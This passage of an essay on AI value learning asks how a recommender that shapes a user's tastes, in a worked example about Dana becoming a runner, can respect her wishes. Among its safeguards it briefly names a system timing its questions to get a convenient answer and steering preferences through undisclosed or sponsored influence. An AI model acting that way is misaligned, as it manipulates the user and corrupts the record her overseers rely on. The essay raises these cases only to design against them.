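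So if $\lambda$ is above 0.4, all three selves sustain themselves. Bernheim and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If nobody with another outlook would enjoy your favourite activity as much as you do, you will keep your outlook once $\lambda$ is high enough. They also prove that if a person would rate everything higher under one of two outlooks, they will move to that happier outlook, sometimes in stages. This could equally describe someone learning to enjoy life or someone coming to accept a bad situation because minding it hurts.

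The theory describes how people choose an outlook, so it doesn't tell a designer which $\lambda$ a value learner should use. The formula also leaves out Dana's wish, since $r_{\text{current}}$ measures only how much she would enjoy running given her present tastes. Adding a bonus for becoming R would break the tie with M, but the size of the bonus would again depend on her friends.

*The View from Manywhere* considers a similar choice on a smaller scale. On a rainy day, after a journal has rejected your paper, you see a nice dessert on the counter. Your true preference might be what you want at that moment, the outcome of a kind of bargaining between you and the person you imagine being this afternoon, or what an enlightened version of you would decide. *The View from Manywhere* favours the bargaining, but accepts that its result will probably depend on the context. This seems a sensible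 way to decide about a dessert, because you will be much the same person in the afternoon. But Dana would have to imagine R and M before bargaining with either, and because she knows far more runners than musicians, she would probably represent R's interests better.

#### Approval before and after

A stricter rule requires both judges to agree, as Pettigrew suggested for nudges. Dana has to rank a future self first tonight, and that self has to be glad of the change later.

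| Possible self | Dana's ranking tonight | Does that self approve later? | Passes both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | First | Yes | Yes |
| M | Second | Yes | No |
| B | Third | Yes | No |
| Online gambler | Last | Yes | No |

Only R passes. Each test excludes something the other would allow. The first excludes the gambler, who would approve of himself, and the second would exclude a version of R who ran every day and hated it. The first test has to be strict, because if Dana only had to prefer a self to B, M would also pass, and the system would need her ranking to choose between R and M.

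Requiring both approvals can also block good changes. Charlie approves of his unhealthy thoughts, so he might refuse the change he would later be most grateful for. The test also doesn't account for where the first approval came from. If Dana's friends had been musical, she would have ranked M first, and M would have been the only self to pass. The test protects her from changes she would reject now or regret later, but it can't show that her friends led her to the better of two good lives.

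### Safeguards for a system that shapes what it measures

Since no judge is free of influence, a value learner should at least be able to show how much of the influence was its own. Before it suggests a run, it should record Dana's wish in her own words, with the date, her reasons, and how she ranks the other selves. It could also note who her friends are and what she has been watching lately. If she later wishes for something else, she can compare the two wishes instead of relying on her memory of the first. The record also makes gradual drift easier to notice, because each new wish is compared with the original as well as with last month's.

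The system should then tell her specifically what it has done. It could say that it suggested running 14 times this month and music twice, that it put her friends' runs at the top of the screen, and that a shoe company paid for one of the suggestions. Dana may still want to run after reading this. If she is annoyed, the system has learned something about her wish that it would not have learned from another month of running data.

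The system should ask Dana again on dates set in advance, so that it can't wait for an evening when she is likely to give a convenient answer. At least one of these dates could follow a few weeks without any suggestions. This would not remove the effect of three months of running, but it would show whether the wish lasts without daily encouragement. If the new answer differs from the recorded one, the system should stop promoting either taste and show Dana both answers. It should not favor the old wish just for coming first, which would be lock-in, or the new one just for being current.

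Mistakes do less harm when a plan is reversible. Kanwal and Tran argue that the less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it should protect their future options, including their ability to change what they value. For Dana, this favours the short, easy runs, which would preserve her enjoyment of television, over the three hard months. She could also keep one evening a month for concerts. The gentler plan takes longer, and some tastes may never develop without a period of commitment, so she should be free to choose the harder plan if she knows what she may not get back.

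OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company intends its models to behave, already covers some of this. OpenAI wants its models to help users "make their own best decisions", which includes working to understand their goals and not steering them with an agenda. That rule clearly applies to an assistant that promotes running for a sponsor, but less clearly to one that has no agenda and gradually makes Dana a runner by repeating whichever suggestions she accepts most often. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the spec.

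*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, refers to reflection more directly. It treats relying on Claude as acceptable partly if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. It also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. The reflection standard works well when different ways of reflecting lead to the same answer. Someone who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn programming will probably be happy to have relied on Claude, however long they think about it. Dana, though, might endorse months of encouragement to run after reflecting with her friends by the river, and regret them after reflecting with a string quartet. To apply this standard to her tastes, an assistant would have to ask her whose company she wants to reflect in.
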